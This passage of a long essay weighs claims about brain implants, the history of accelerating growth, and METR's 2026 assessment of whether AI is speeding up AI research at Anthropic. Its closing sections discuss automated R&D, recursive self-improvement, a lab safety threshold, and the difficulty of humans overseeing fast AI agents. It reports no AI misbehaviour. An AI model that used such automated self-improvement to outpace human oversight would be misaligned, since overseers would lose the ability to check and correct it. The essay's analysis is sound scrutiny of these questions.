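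The bit rate also depends on how it is calculated. Paradromics' *Think Fast* puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, not 15. Estimates this high assume that the listener uses little of the context, so each syllable counts as more surprising than it would be to someone following the conversation. On that scale, an implant producing 75 words a minute would reach about 20 bits per second, but it would still be half as fast as talking, because the method raises both figures in proportion.

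The estimate of a billion bits per second for the senses has a similar problem. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that it comes from multiplying about 6 million light receptors in one eye by 270 bits per second each. Neighbouring receptors receive much the same light, so much of this total is repetition, which the estimate of 10 bits per second for behaviour leaves out. Counting every muscle fibre would make human output look enormous too. The gap between the two estimates is therefore exaggerated, but correcting the sensory figure would not raise the one for behaviour.

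Musk's argument could still hold if thought is faster than anything people can express. Every measurement so far comes from behaviour, so someone who feels that an idea arrives all at once but takes minutes to write down might be right. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the speed of unexpressed thought is an open question, but doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace.

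Jiang also separates three things that "bandwidth" can mean: how many signals a device can record, how many brain states software can distinguish in them, and how much of this the person means to say. A decoder with more electrodes might detect a word that the user considered and rejected. Someone still has to decide whether to send it, and that decision takes time. More electrodes would make decoding more accurate and robust, but each further increase would add less to what a person can express.

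Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of most of his electrodes soon after surgery, when the threads carrying them slipped out of place. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes were working when, by Musk's account, Arbaugh set a record for cursor control. Cursor speeds near 10 bits per second therefore don't need a thousand electrodes, at least in some people. Speech seems to need more electrodes, since sounds differ in finer ways than cursor directions do.

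Neural interface companies have a reason to want high data rates to matter. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* disputes that 10 bits per second captures everything, and the company advertises a device that transmits more than 200. It measured that rate before its human trial began, so the figure describes the hardware, not how much a person can communicate through it. Angle nevertheless concedes, against his commercial interest, that the ten-bit estimate undercuts stories in which interfaces let people transcend their limits.

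### Agents make each bit go further

In the last week of October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man in its speech trial, building prototypes with him. When he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, an agent running on Grok, an AI model from one of Musk's companies, would carry out the task on his computer (Tesla Mag). He also phoned his wife using the implant's synthetic voice.

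Neuralink presents the agent as a first sign of what a faster link to machines will allow. The agent may help the man a great deal, but it weakens the bandwidth argument. A ten-word request carries about 60 bits, and an agent can turn it into hours of work. A healthy user can say those ten words in four seconds, and this man would need eight at 75 words a minute. As agents get better at guessing what people want, people need to tell them less.

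Supervising AI agents is harder than instructing them, because the supervisor has to take in what they produce. Suppose one AI system writes 6,000 words a minute, about 25 times as fast as most people read, and a company may run thousands of copies. Even with an interface that let them read ten times faster, people would be far behind a single copy, so they would still depend on summaries, spot checks and other AI systems. None of the trials tests anything like faster reading. The closest is Neuralink's vision project, which aims to give blind people some vision by stimulating the brain.

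The link in the other direction, from interfaces to better AI, is no stronger. In theory, implants could make AI researchers more productive. But by Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends a tenth of the day typing or speaking to computers would work only 1.11 times as fast if an implant made that part instantaneous. Recordings from implants could also serve as training data. But even if participants had expressed 10 bits per second throughout all 50,000 hours, they would have produced the equivalent of about 300 million words, and developers already train language models on trillions.

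Kurzweil once hoped that observing the brain would show engineers how to build intelligence. But a thousand electrodes, even if each recorded a single neuron, would cover only about one in 84 million of the brain's neurons, nearly all in the areas that control movement. AI has transformed neural interfaces, but they have not measurably improved AI so far.

### A thousand times as many electrodes

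Kurzweil's merger needs at least a million connections, roughly a thousand times as many as Neuralink's implant has. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected published recordings going back to the 1950s and found that the number of nerve cells researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, would take about 70 years, and reaching ten million connections would take more than 90.

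Electrode counts in human implants have grown slightly faster. The first participant in the BrainGate trials, the academic programme that Harrell later joined, received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024. The count therefore doubled every 5.7 years, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 57 years. Neuralink plans to go to 3,000 electrodes. If it does so by early 2028, the count will have doubled about every two and a half years since Arbaugh's operation, and a thousandfold increase at that rate would take about 26 years. To meet Kurzweil's date in the 2030s, the count would have to double roughly every year from now on.

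Trends fitted to three or four devices are weak evidence, and a new method can depart from them. In 2021 researchers used a microscope to record up to a million cells at once in a mouse. The animals were genetically modified so that active cells glowed, surgeons had replaced part of the skull with a window, and the microscope took only a couple of readings per second. This method would be hard to use in people, but it shows that the seven-year rate is not fixed.

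AI is already improving neural interfaces without adding electrodes. During Harrell's trial, Card and colleagues replaced their decoder with a newer type of neural network and reached 99.2% accuracy with the same 256 electrodes. This helps with speech, where the language model can predict likely sentences. But it can't recover activity that no electrode recorded, and Kurzweil's extended neocortex would need to exchange signals with a great many cells whose activity no model could infer.

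AI could also help engineers design better implants, but it would not shorten the trials. Suppose that three of the seven years in each doubling go into design and four into testing on animals and people. Even if AI cut the design time to nothing, ten doublings would still take 40 years. If each generation instead brought a tenfold increase, three generations would give about the same total increase with only twelve years of testing.

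Larger increases in the number of electrodes face physical problems. Neuralink's implant has 16 electrodes on each thread, so a million electrodes would require 62,500 threads, and each thread damages some tissue as it goes in. The electronics also produce heat, and brain tissue tolerates a rise of only about one degree, so an implant with a thousand times as many channels would have to use about a thousandth of the power per channel. AI may well help with these problems, though nobody has shown that it can solve them at this scale.

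Two companies hope to avoid threads. Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil joined, is still testing its inhaled nanoparticles in mice. The particles would travel from the nose to the brain and exchange signals with a device outside the head. A human skull is several millimetres thick and a mouse's is a fraction of a millimetre, so a signal that gets through a mouse's skull may not get through a person's. The company would also have to show that enough particles reach the right cells, that they do no harm there, and that the body can eventually get rid of them.

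Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to connect to nerve cells through molecules instead of electrodes, using methods such as ultrasound, which passes through tissue much better than light does. One of its founders, the Caltech engineer Mikhail Shapiro, had developed proteins that make cells visible to ultrasound. Molecules like these are probably essential, because without them ultrasound mainly tracks blood flow, which lags a second or more behind the nerve cells, while a speaker produces around ten phonemes a second. The idea is plausible, but the company has no results in people to support the merger its name implies.

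### Coupling brains to quantum computers

The Quantum Brain Networks project used ordinary computers to link brains and qubits. In 2024, Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and their co-authors proposed a stranger link, between qubits inside the brain and qubits in a quantum processor. They conjecture that conscious experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms, and that a larger superposition brings a richer experience. If so, the link should expand what a person experiences, and the person could report it.

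The link between brain and processor would also have to be quantum, so that the two could share one entangled state. If each held ten qubits, describing the two sets separately would take 2¹⁰ amplitudes each, or 2,048 in total. Describing an entangled state of all twenty qubits can take 2²⁰ amplitudes, or more than a million. An ordinary cable or an implant's radio signal cannot create this entangled state, because it carries only the results of measurements.

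Nobody has found anything in the brain that works as a qubit. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition involving a nerve cell's electrical activity would collapse in less than a trillionth of a second, while the cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Neven and his co-authors therefore suggest starting with simpler tests. One uses xenon, an anaesthetic gas whose isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property. A 2018 experiment on mice found that isotopes with spin were weaker anaesthetics. This would fit a quantum effect on consciousness, but the result needs repeating.

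Even if this proposal succeeded completely, it would change what people experience. A person could see richer colours, or feel something there is no word for, without becoming any better at physics. Of all the proposals for joining brains to machines, this one has the least to do with runaway growth in ability.

### Would it still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises an objection that better hardware can't resolve. In *Artificial You* (2019), she asks whether someone who undergoes radical enhancement would still be the same person afterward. If not, the original person would die and a more intelligent successor would take their place.

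Schneider's argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On one view it is the brain or body, so replacing large parts of the brain with electronics ends the person at some point. Kurzweil instead holds that a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material as a river survives a change of water. Schneider replies that a machine could scan your brain and build a perfect duplicate while you were still alive. Two people would then have your pattern and you would be only one of them, so having the same pattern cannot be enough to make someone the same person.

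Someone who holds the pattern view can add that the pattern must continue without a break, which rules out the duplicate and allows gradual replacement. But the expansion of the mind that Kurzweil forecasts, by a factor of millions within a few years, would change the pattern far more than ageing or education does, so it might end the person even on his own theory.

Defenders of merging can reply that people already survive large changes. An adult shares few memories and opinions with the five-year-old they once were, yet hardly anybody thinks the child has died. Philosophers disagree about how much change, or how rapid a change, a person can survive, and Schneider herself recommends humility about the question.

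The objection does not apply to today's implants. Harrell uses his to joke with his family and do his job, and it has made him more recognisably himself. Nor would it apply to a healthy person who used an implant to give orders to an AI system, since only the person's tools would change. It does apply when the machine does most of the thinking, which is the case Kurzweil and Musk have in mind when they present merging as the way for people to avoid being left behind.

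## Has technological progress been accelerating?

The fear of being left behind is based on the assumption that technological progress is speeding up. Whether it has sped up in the past depends partly on how it is measured.

### The same record on different scales

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady pace, and some researchers conclude that their progress is only linear. But an Elo rating is a logarithm. As Ord points out, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Suppose that a program gains 50 points a year on a human champion who never changes, and leave out draws:

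| Year | Program's rating lead | Odds of beating the champion | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The same games give a straight line when plotted as ratings, an exponential when plotted as odds and an S-curve when plotted as games won. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale therefore matters less for judging whether growth is singular than for judging whether it is exponential.

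From 1980 to 2008, American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 to 150, while spending on agricultural research stayed about the same. The percentage growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%. Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that some economists see this as a slowdown, while others don't because the same research effort kept adding the same number of bushels. Most economists use percentages, since in their models a constant percentage improvement in technology gives constant percentage growth in income. When they say that progress has slowed, they usually mean that the percentage growth rate has fallen.

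### Ten thousand years of rising growth rates

Economic growth has certainly accelerated over the past thousand years, and a short calculation by the economist Paul Romer proves it without medieval statistics. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the website The Roots of Progress, repeats the calculation. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years, the average person in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. That is impossible, so growth must once have been far slower.

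For longer periods, the best yardstick is population, because before the industrial era better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles population estimates going back a million years. The doubling times below are calculated from its growth rates, each of which is an average up to the next date in the paper's full series.

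| Date | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
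| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer explained the pattern with two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more if a million people use it than if ten do. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to the population, p:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

The second assumption is that population rises until income falls back to subsistence. Land is fixed, so output is A·p^α with α below 1, and each extra person adds less food than the last. The population that can live at subsistence is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), which means that its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times that of technology:

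(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1 − α)

If land's share of output, 1 − α, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so population follows a hyperbola. The table fits this well between 1500 and 1960, when the growth rate was between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points per billion people in every row. By 1980 it had fallen to 0.4.

Kremer also tested the idea on societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. The societies that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. There are only a handful of these cases, but they make the theory more credible because the oldest figures in the million-year series are poorly supported. Hanson (2000) notes that those figures come from an author who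 cited no sources for them and never put them through peer review.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth law to economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The law has the same form as the standard model of an intelligence explosion, with random shocks added to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives an exponent of about 1.55, so each doubling of the world economy raised its growth rate by about 46% on average. Extrapolated from 2019, the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

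Roodman's explanation is that an economy can reinvest in technology as well as in workers, machines and skills. Suppose each of the four starts at 1 and output starts at 1 a year. After a generation of reinvestment, each has doubled, to 2. Doubling workers, machines and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation adds 4 to each, making 6, and output rises to 36. The one after that adds 36, making 42. Ord's yearly feedback loop produced the same numbers. Roodman doesn't expect real infinities either, because inventions take time to spread.

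The early part of Roodman's data is not independent of Kremer's. Most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so estimates of output are largely population estimates multiplied by about $400 per person per year. The curve also fits the industrial era less well than it appears to when plotted over the whole of history. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above almost all the simulated histories, and every figure since 1990 was low relative to them.

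That pattern suits Hanson's description better. Hanson, an economist, modelled history as a sequence of exponential eras (hunting, farming and industry), each with a much shorter doubling time than the last. He expected a fourth era to have a doubling time of days. A smooth hyperbola and a sequence of exponentials look similar over the long run, but they lead to different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, its rate should already be rising gradually, whereas in a sequence of exponentials the rate can stay steady for centuries and then jump, and the steady period doesn't help predict when.

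### Friday 13 November 2026

Roodman's 2047 date has a predecessor that people can now check. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. They argued that animals compete as they become more crowded, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster. Their formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until Friday 13 November 2026, raised to the power 0.99, so it reaches infinity on that date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) repeats their most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

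The choice of a Friday the thirteenth was presumably a joke, but the fit was remarkable. The typical error was about 7%. By their own reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares their formula with what happened next:

| Year | Population by the 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
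| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

World population stayed above the doomsday curve for thirty years, and in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' forecasts. But the population growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it has since halved. Population fell below the curve in about 1993 and was about 8.3 billion on the predicted doomsday.

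According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the population boom happened because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because people chose to have more babies. Parents then had fewer children as child deaths fell and contraception and city life spread. The birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

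Von Foerster and his colleagues put a margin of only five and a half years on their date. They based that margin on how closely the data fit one formula, assuming the formula would continue to hold. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post with an interactive version of the formula, points out that a slightly steeper curve with a doomsday around 2100 also fits the past data reasonably well.

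The mechanism behind the curve was a better guide. In a fuller version of his model, Kremer let population adjust slowly, so that incomes could rise when technology improved faster than population grew. If richer parents have fewer children, population growth must eventually fall. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same fall in fertility to explain why world growth accelerated for ten thousand years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. More output used to lead to more people and therefore more ideas, but now it mostly makes people richer. Hyperbolic growth continues only while every link in its feedback loop holds, and earlier data may not show that a link is about to break.

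### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for a general acceleration goes back much further than Kremer's. In his 2005 book he plotted the time between important events, such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. With both axes logarithmic and time measured backwards from the present, the points fall close to a straight line.

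Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to internet use, had assembled one of the lists himself. He objected that people remember recent events more vividly and count more of them as important. This bias alone could produce the whole chart. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, only because the past gets hazier with distance. The gap after each event is half its age, which makes a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in the year 1000 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in the year 1000.

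Taken literally, the line also implies that infinitely many milestones occurred before the present, because each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. This is singular growth, which would have reached infinity on the day the chart was drawn. Kurzweil has always rejected singular growth, so even he cannot accept the whole line.

Modis also disputed the shape of the curve. In 2002 he assumed that milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event added multiplied by the time until the next one, so an event followed by a short gap must have added a lot of complexity. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the result and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon begin to fall. The exponential put the next milestone within about fifteen years of the last one on his list, which was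 in the 1990s, while the S-curve put it in the 2030s. Testing these forecasts requires deciding whether events like the smartphone belong on the same list as the discovery of DNA's structure.

Kurzweil replied that he had not picked the events himself. He used fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and each showed the same acceleration. This answers the charge of personal cherry-picking but not Modis's objection, because the people who made the lists all lived at roughly the same time and would share a bias towards the recent past. On the S-curve, Kurzweil argued, as he does about computer chips, that a new curve starts when an old one levels off.

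His case for the overall pattern is stronger. If progress had been steady, a bias in memory could hardly explain why life stayed single-celled for two billion years while only a few thousand years separate writing from the computer. The spread of technology also shows acceleration, without anyone having to choose milestones. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, report that countries took on average 130 years to adopt the mechanised spindle of 1779, 46 years to adopt the telegraph and 6 to adopt the modern internet. This is good evidence that inventions now spread faster, but it doesn't show whether they appear more often or matter more.

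### More researchers for the same growth

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with its results in several industries. They found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each further percentage gain in crop yields, and each extra year of life saved by medicine, also took more research than the one before.

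They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the going wage for scientists, so the number also reflects spending on laboratories and machines. They define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by this number, which can mislead people who take the phrase in its everyday sense. *Draft for comment* compares this to a firm with five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year. If the firm doubles its sales every year by doubling its staff, each person still sells $1 million, but growth per salesperson halves every year.

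Critics have also pointed out that chip engineers work on energy use as well as transistor counts, and that progress often means replacing a technology instead of refining it, as when cars replaced horses. Bloom and his colleagues tried to answer this with broader measures, including life expectancy, company sales and total factor productivity. By all of these, constant percentage growth still took more and more research. Clancy reviewed the evidence and found few exceptions, but left open whether the cause is nature or the way institutions organise research.

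Ideas can get harder to find without slowing growth at all. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of technology is

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

This rate stays constant if the number of researchers, L, grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Suppose λ and β are both 1. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology also improves by 2% a year for as long as that growth lasts. If the number instead stays fixed, technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it has doubled. American corn followed this pattern between 1980 and 2008.

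Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year and the number of chip researchers by about 7%, so the ratio λ/β for chips was about 5. Each doubling took only 14% more researchers than the previous one. For total factor productivity in the American economy, estimates by Bloom and his colleagues imply a ratio of only about a third. In the model of automated research, a feedback loop runs away if this ratio is above 1. The ratio for chips is well above that threshold and the ratio for the economy as a whole is below it, although the economy includes much that faster research cannot speed up.

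The ratio also explains why a fivefold increase in the number of American scientists and engineers between 1950 and 1987 left growth in income per person roughly unchanged. Such increases cannot continue forever, because countries can raise the share of their people in research only so far and populations are levelling off.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure relies on citations. If later authors cite a paper but not the older work it built on, the paper has presumably replaced that work. Let i be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, j the number that cite both it and its sources, and k the number that cite only the sources. The score is

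(i − j)/(i + j + k)

and runs from −1 to 1. With 30 papers of the first type, 50 of the second and 20 of the third, it is −0.2. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

In 2024, a team led by Vincent Holst found a flaw in the analysis. If the database has no record of a paper's sources, later citations of those sources can't be counted, so j and k are both zero and the paper scores 1. Such gaps are far more common in older records. Suppose that every ordinary paper scores 0, and that references are missing for 10% of papers from 1945 and 1% of papers from 2010. The average falls from 0.10 to 0.01, a drop of 90%, even though science has not changed. After the team removed the papers with missing references, most of the decline disappeared. The software Park's team used to draw its charts had apparently left out the scores of 1, which helps explain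 why nobody had noticed the flaw.

Other researchers found a similar fault in the patent figures, which lacked citations to patents from before 1976. Park, Leahey and Funk reply that they still find a decline after adjusting for missing references. Any such decline would have to be much smaller than the one in the headlines, and the score is now too doubtful to be evidence of a slowdown.

Some simpler measures still suggest that science now takes more effort to make the same progress. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, the scientists showed no clear preference for those made since the 1940s over earlier ones, though far more people now do research. A survey like this has the opposite weakness to Modis's, since it may underrate recent discoveries whose importance will take decades to become obvious.

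### Productivity since 1919

Total factor productivity is a broader test because it covers every technology that firms use. It is what remains after economists subtract the contribution of extra labour and capital from the growth of output. If output rises by 10% and the extra inputs account for 9 points of that, the remaining 1% is productivity growth. Cowen and Southwood give these averages for the United States:

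| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1919 to 1948 | well over 2% |
| 1948 to 1973 | about 2% |
| 1973 to 1995 | about 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | at times 2% or more |
| After the financial crisis of 2008 | well below 1% |

Productivity rises by 64% in 25 years if it grows at 2% a year, but by only 13% at 0.5%. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that electricity, cars, clean water and antibiotics transformed life in a way later inventions will not repeat. Tyler Cowen, who popularised the phrase "the great stagnation", agrees about the slowdown but expects it to end.

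Productivity is an imperfect measure of technology. A new painkiller that gets people back to work counts as extra labour, and a surgeon's new headset counts as extra capital. Clancy cites work that attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to customers spending more on services and workers moving house less often. The statistics partly capture the benefits of free websites, because people pay for phones and connections to use them. This weakens the most popular explanation for the slowdown, that those benefits go unmeasured. Including unpaid work at home makes the slowdown worse, because some of the growth in measured output was work that had moved from homes to firms. The value of cooking, cleaning and childcare at home fell from about 37% of American output in 1965 to 23% in 2017.

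Agriculture is useful for measuring technological progress because a bushel of corn is the same thing it was a century ago. OECD's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* compares two teams' estimates of farm productivity. Both teams find that productivity used to rise by 40 to 50% over twenty years and more recently rose by only 20 to 30%, but they disagree about whether the slowdown began in the 1990s or the 2000s.

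Global measures look better. Cowen and Southwood put recent growth in world output at 3 to 4% a year, which is probably faster than at any time before the Second World War. Much of this growth comes from poorer countries adopting existing technology. That may matter as much as new inventions for living standards, but it is not evidence that the frontier of technology is accelerating.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

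In a paper first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and later a Nobel laureate, asked what signs the economy should show if computing were leading to explosive growth. His answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace everything else. If capital earns a third of national income and quality-adjusted capital per worker grows by 9% a year, capital adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. If capital's share of income rose to two thirds, the same 9% would add 6 points, and the higher output would pay for still more capital.

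Capital's share rises in this way only if firms can easily substitute capital for labour. When capital gets 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms must increase their use of it by more than 10%. Otherwise the cheaper input's share of the economy shrinks, as computing's does in Quiggin's example of weak demand. Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning and applied them to American data since the late 1940s.

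Five of the tests failed, including the most direct one, since productivity growth had not sped up. Two passed, because capital's share of income was rising and computers and software made up a growing part of all capital. Even these trends were so slow that Nordhaus estimated explosive growth was about a century away or more. The tests can show that an economy is not yet on the path to a singularity, but they would not detect a technology that had only just begun to replace labour.

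Newer figures are slightly closer to what Nordhaus's singularity would produce. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and by about 2% a year between 2019 and 2025. Labour's share of income in the same sector fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, so capital's share went on rising. But 2% is no higher than the postwar average, and total factor productivity grew by only a little over 1% in 2024, half its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Productivity growth also rose for a few years in the late 1990s, then slowed again.

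### Which periods sped up

The different yardsticks give a fairly consistent history once the periods are separate:

| Measure | Period | Record |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 10,000 BC to the 1960s | Accelerated, with long interruptions |
| World population | Since 1968 | Slowed, to about half its peak growth rate |
| World output | 10,000 BC to the mid-20th century | Accelerated, most sharply in the 19th century |
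| Income per person, United States | Since 1820 | Steady, at about 1.7% a year |
| Total factor productivity, United States | Since 1973 | Slowed, with a revival around 2000 |
| Corn yields, United States | 1970 to 2021 | Steady in bushels, slowing in percentages |
| Transistors per chip | From the early 1970s to 2014 | Steady exponential, with 18 times the researchers |

Income per person in the richest countries did not grow faster in the age of computers than in the age of steam, as it should have if Kurzweil was right in 2001 that all technology was accelerating. But two centuries of steady growth are weak evidence that growth can never accelerate again. Roodman finds the steady growth harder to explain than the earlier acceleration, since economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

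Extra output once led to more ideas because richer families had more children, and a larger population produced more ideas. That link broke when richer families stopped having more children. Software that could do research would restore it, because a company could use its income to add artificial researchers as quickly as it could buy and install the chips.

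## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Anthropic uses its AI models for research, and in August 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine the effect. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's data on computing power, staffing and test scores, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the gain came from AI's help with the research.

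### How METR arrived at a doubling

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty. Like a chess rating, the index is logarithmic, so a steady gain in points already means exponential progress. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points about 1.9 times as fast as before.

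The result varies with the method of analysis, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains why an earlier company estimate was lower. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) relays an objection from Ord.

| Way of estimating | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
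| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading, with one large model treated as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, which can look like a steeper trend when a line is fitted to the data. The comparison with other companies raises a different doubt, because Anthropic may have started from an unusually low rate and then caught up. METR accepts that this could be why its estimate is too high.

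METR says that it relied more on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are believable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

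METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and Rodriguez notes that hiring or a single breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. However, METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and it has published little of its reasoning for the 80% estimate.

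Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In August the company reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but none of these methods is nearly precise enough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

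### Code, tasks and the work that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure does not cover choosing what to build, designing experiments or deciding what the results mean.

Anthropic had already warned that the volume of code exaggerates the gain. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may use different averages, but nothing METR published suggests that research sped up fivefold between spring and summer.

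In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase in code could mean. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast while extra code was worth little, so researchers spent the time they saved on other things. Alternatively, coding might have sped up much less, with each extra piece of code worth more. In the first case, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding would need about 17% of the day to produce eight times the code at 23 times the speed. That would leave 83% of the day for other work, only about 1.7 times as much as before.

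Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses this share to measure how far AI is building its own successor. Claude models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the research. The share also depends on how the raters divide research into tasks, and on whether a routine data job counts as much as a new training method. McCandlish's reading is that METR concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

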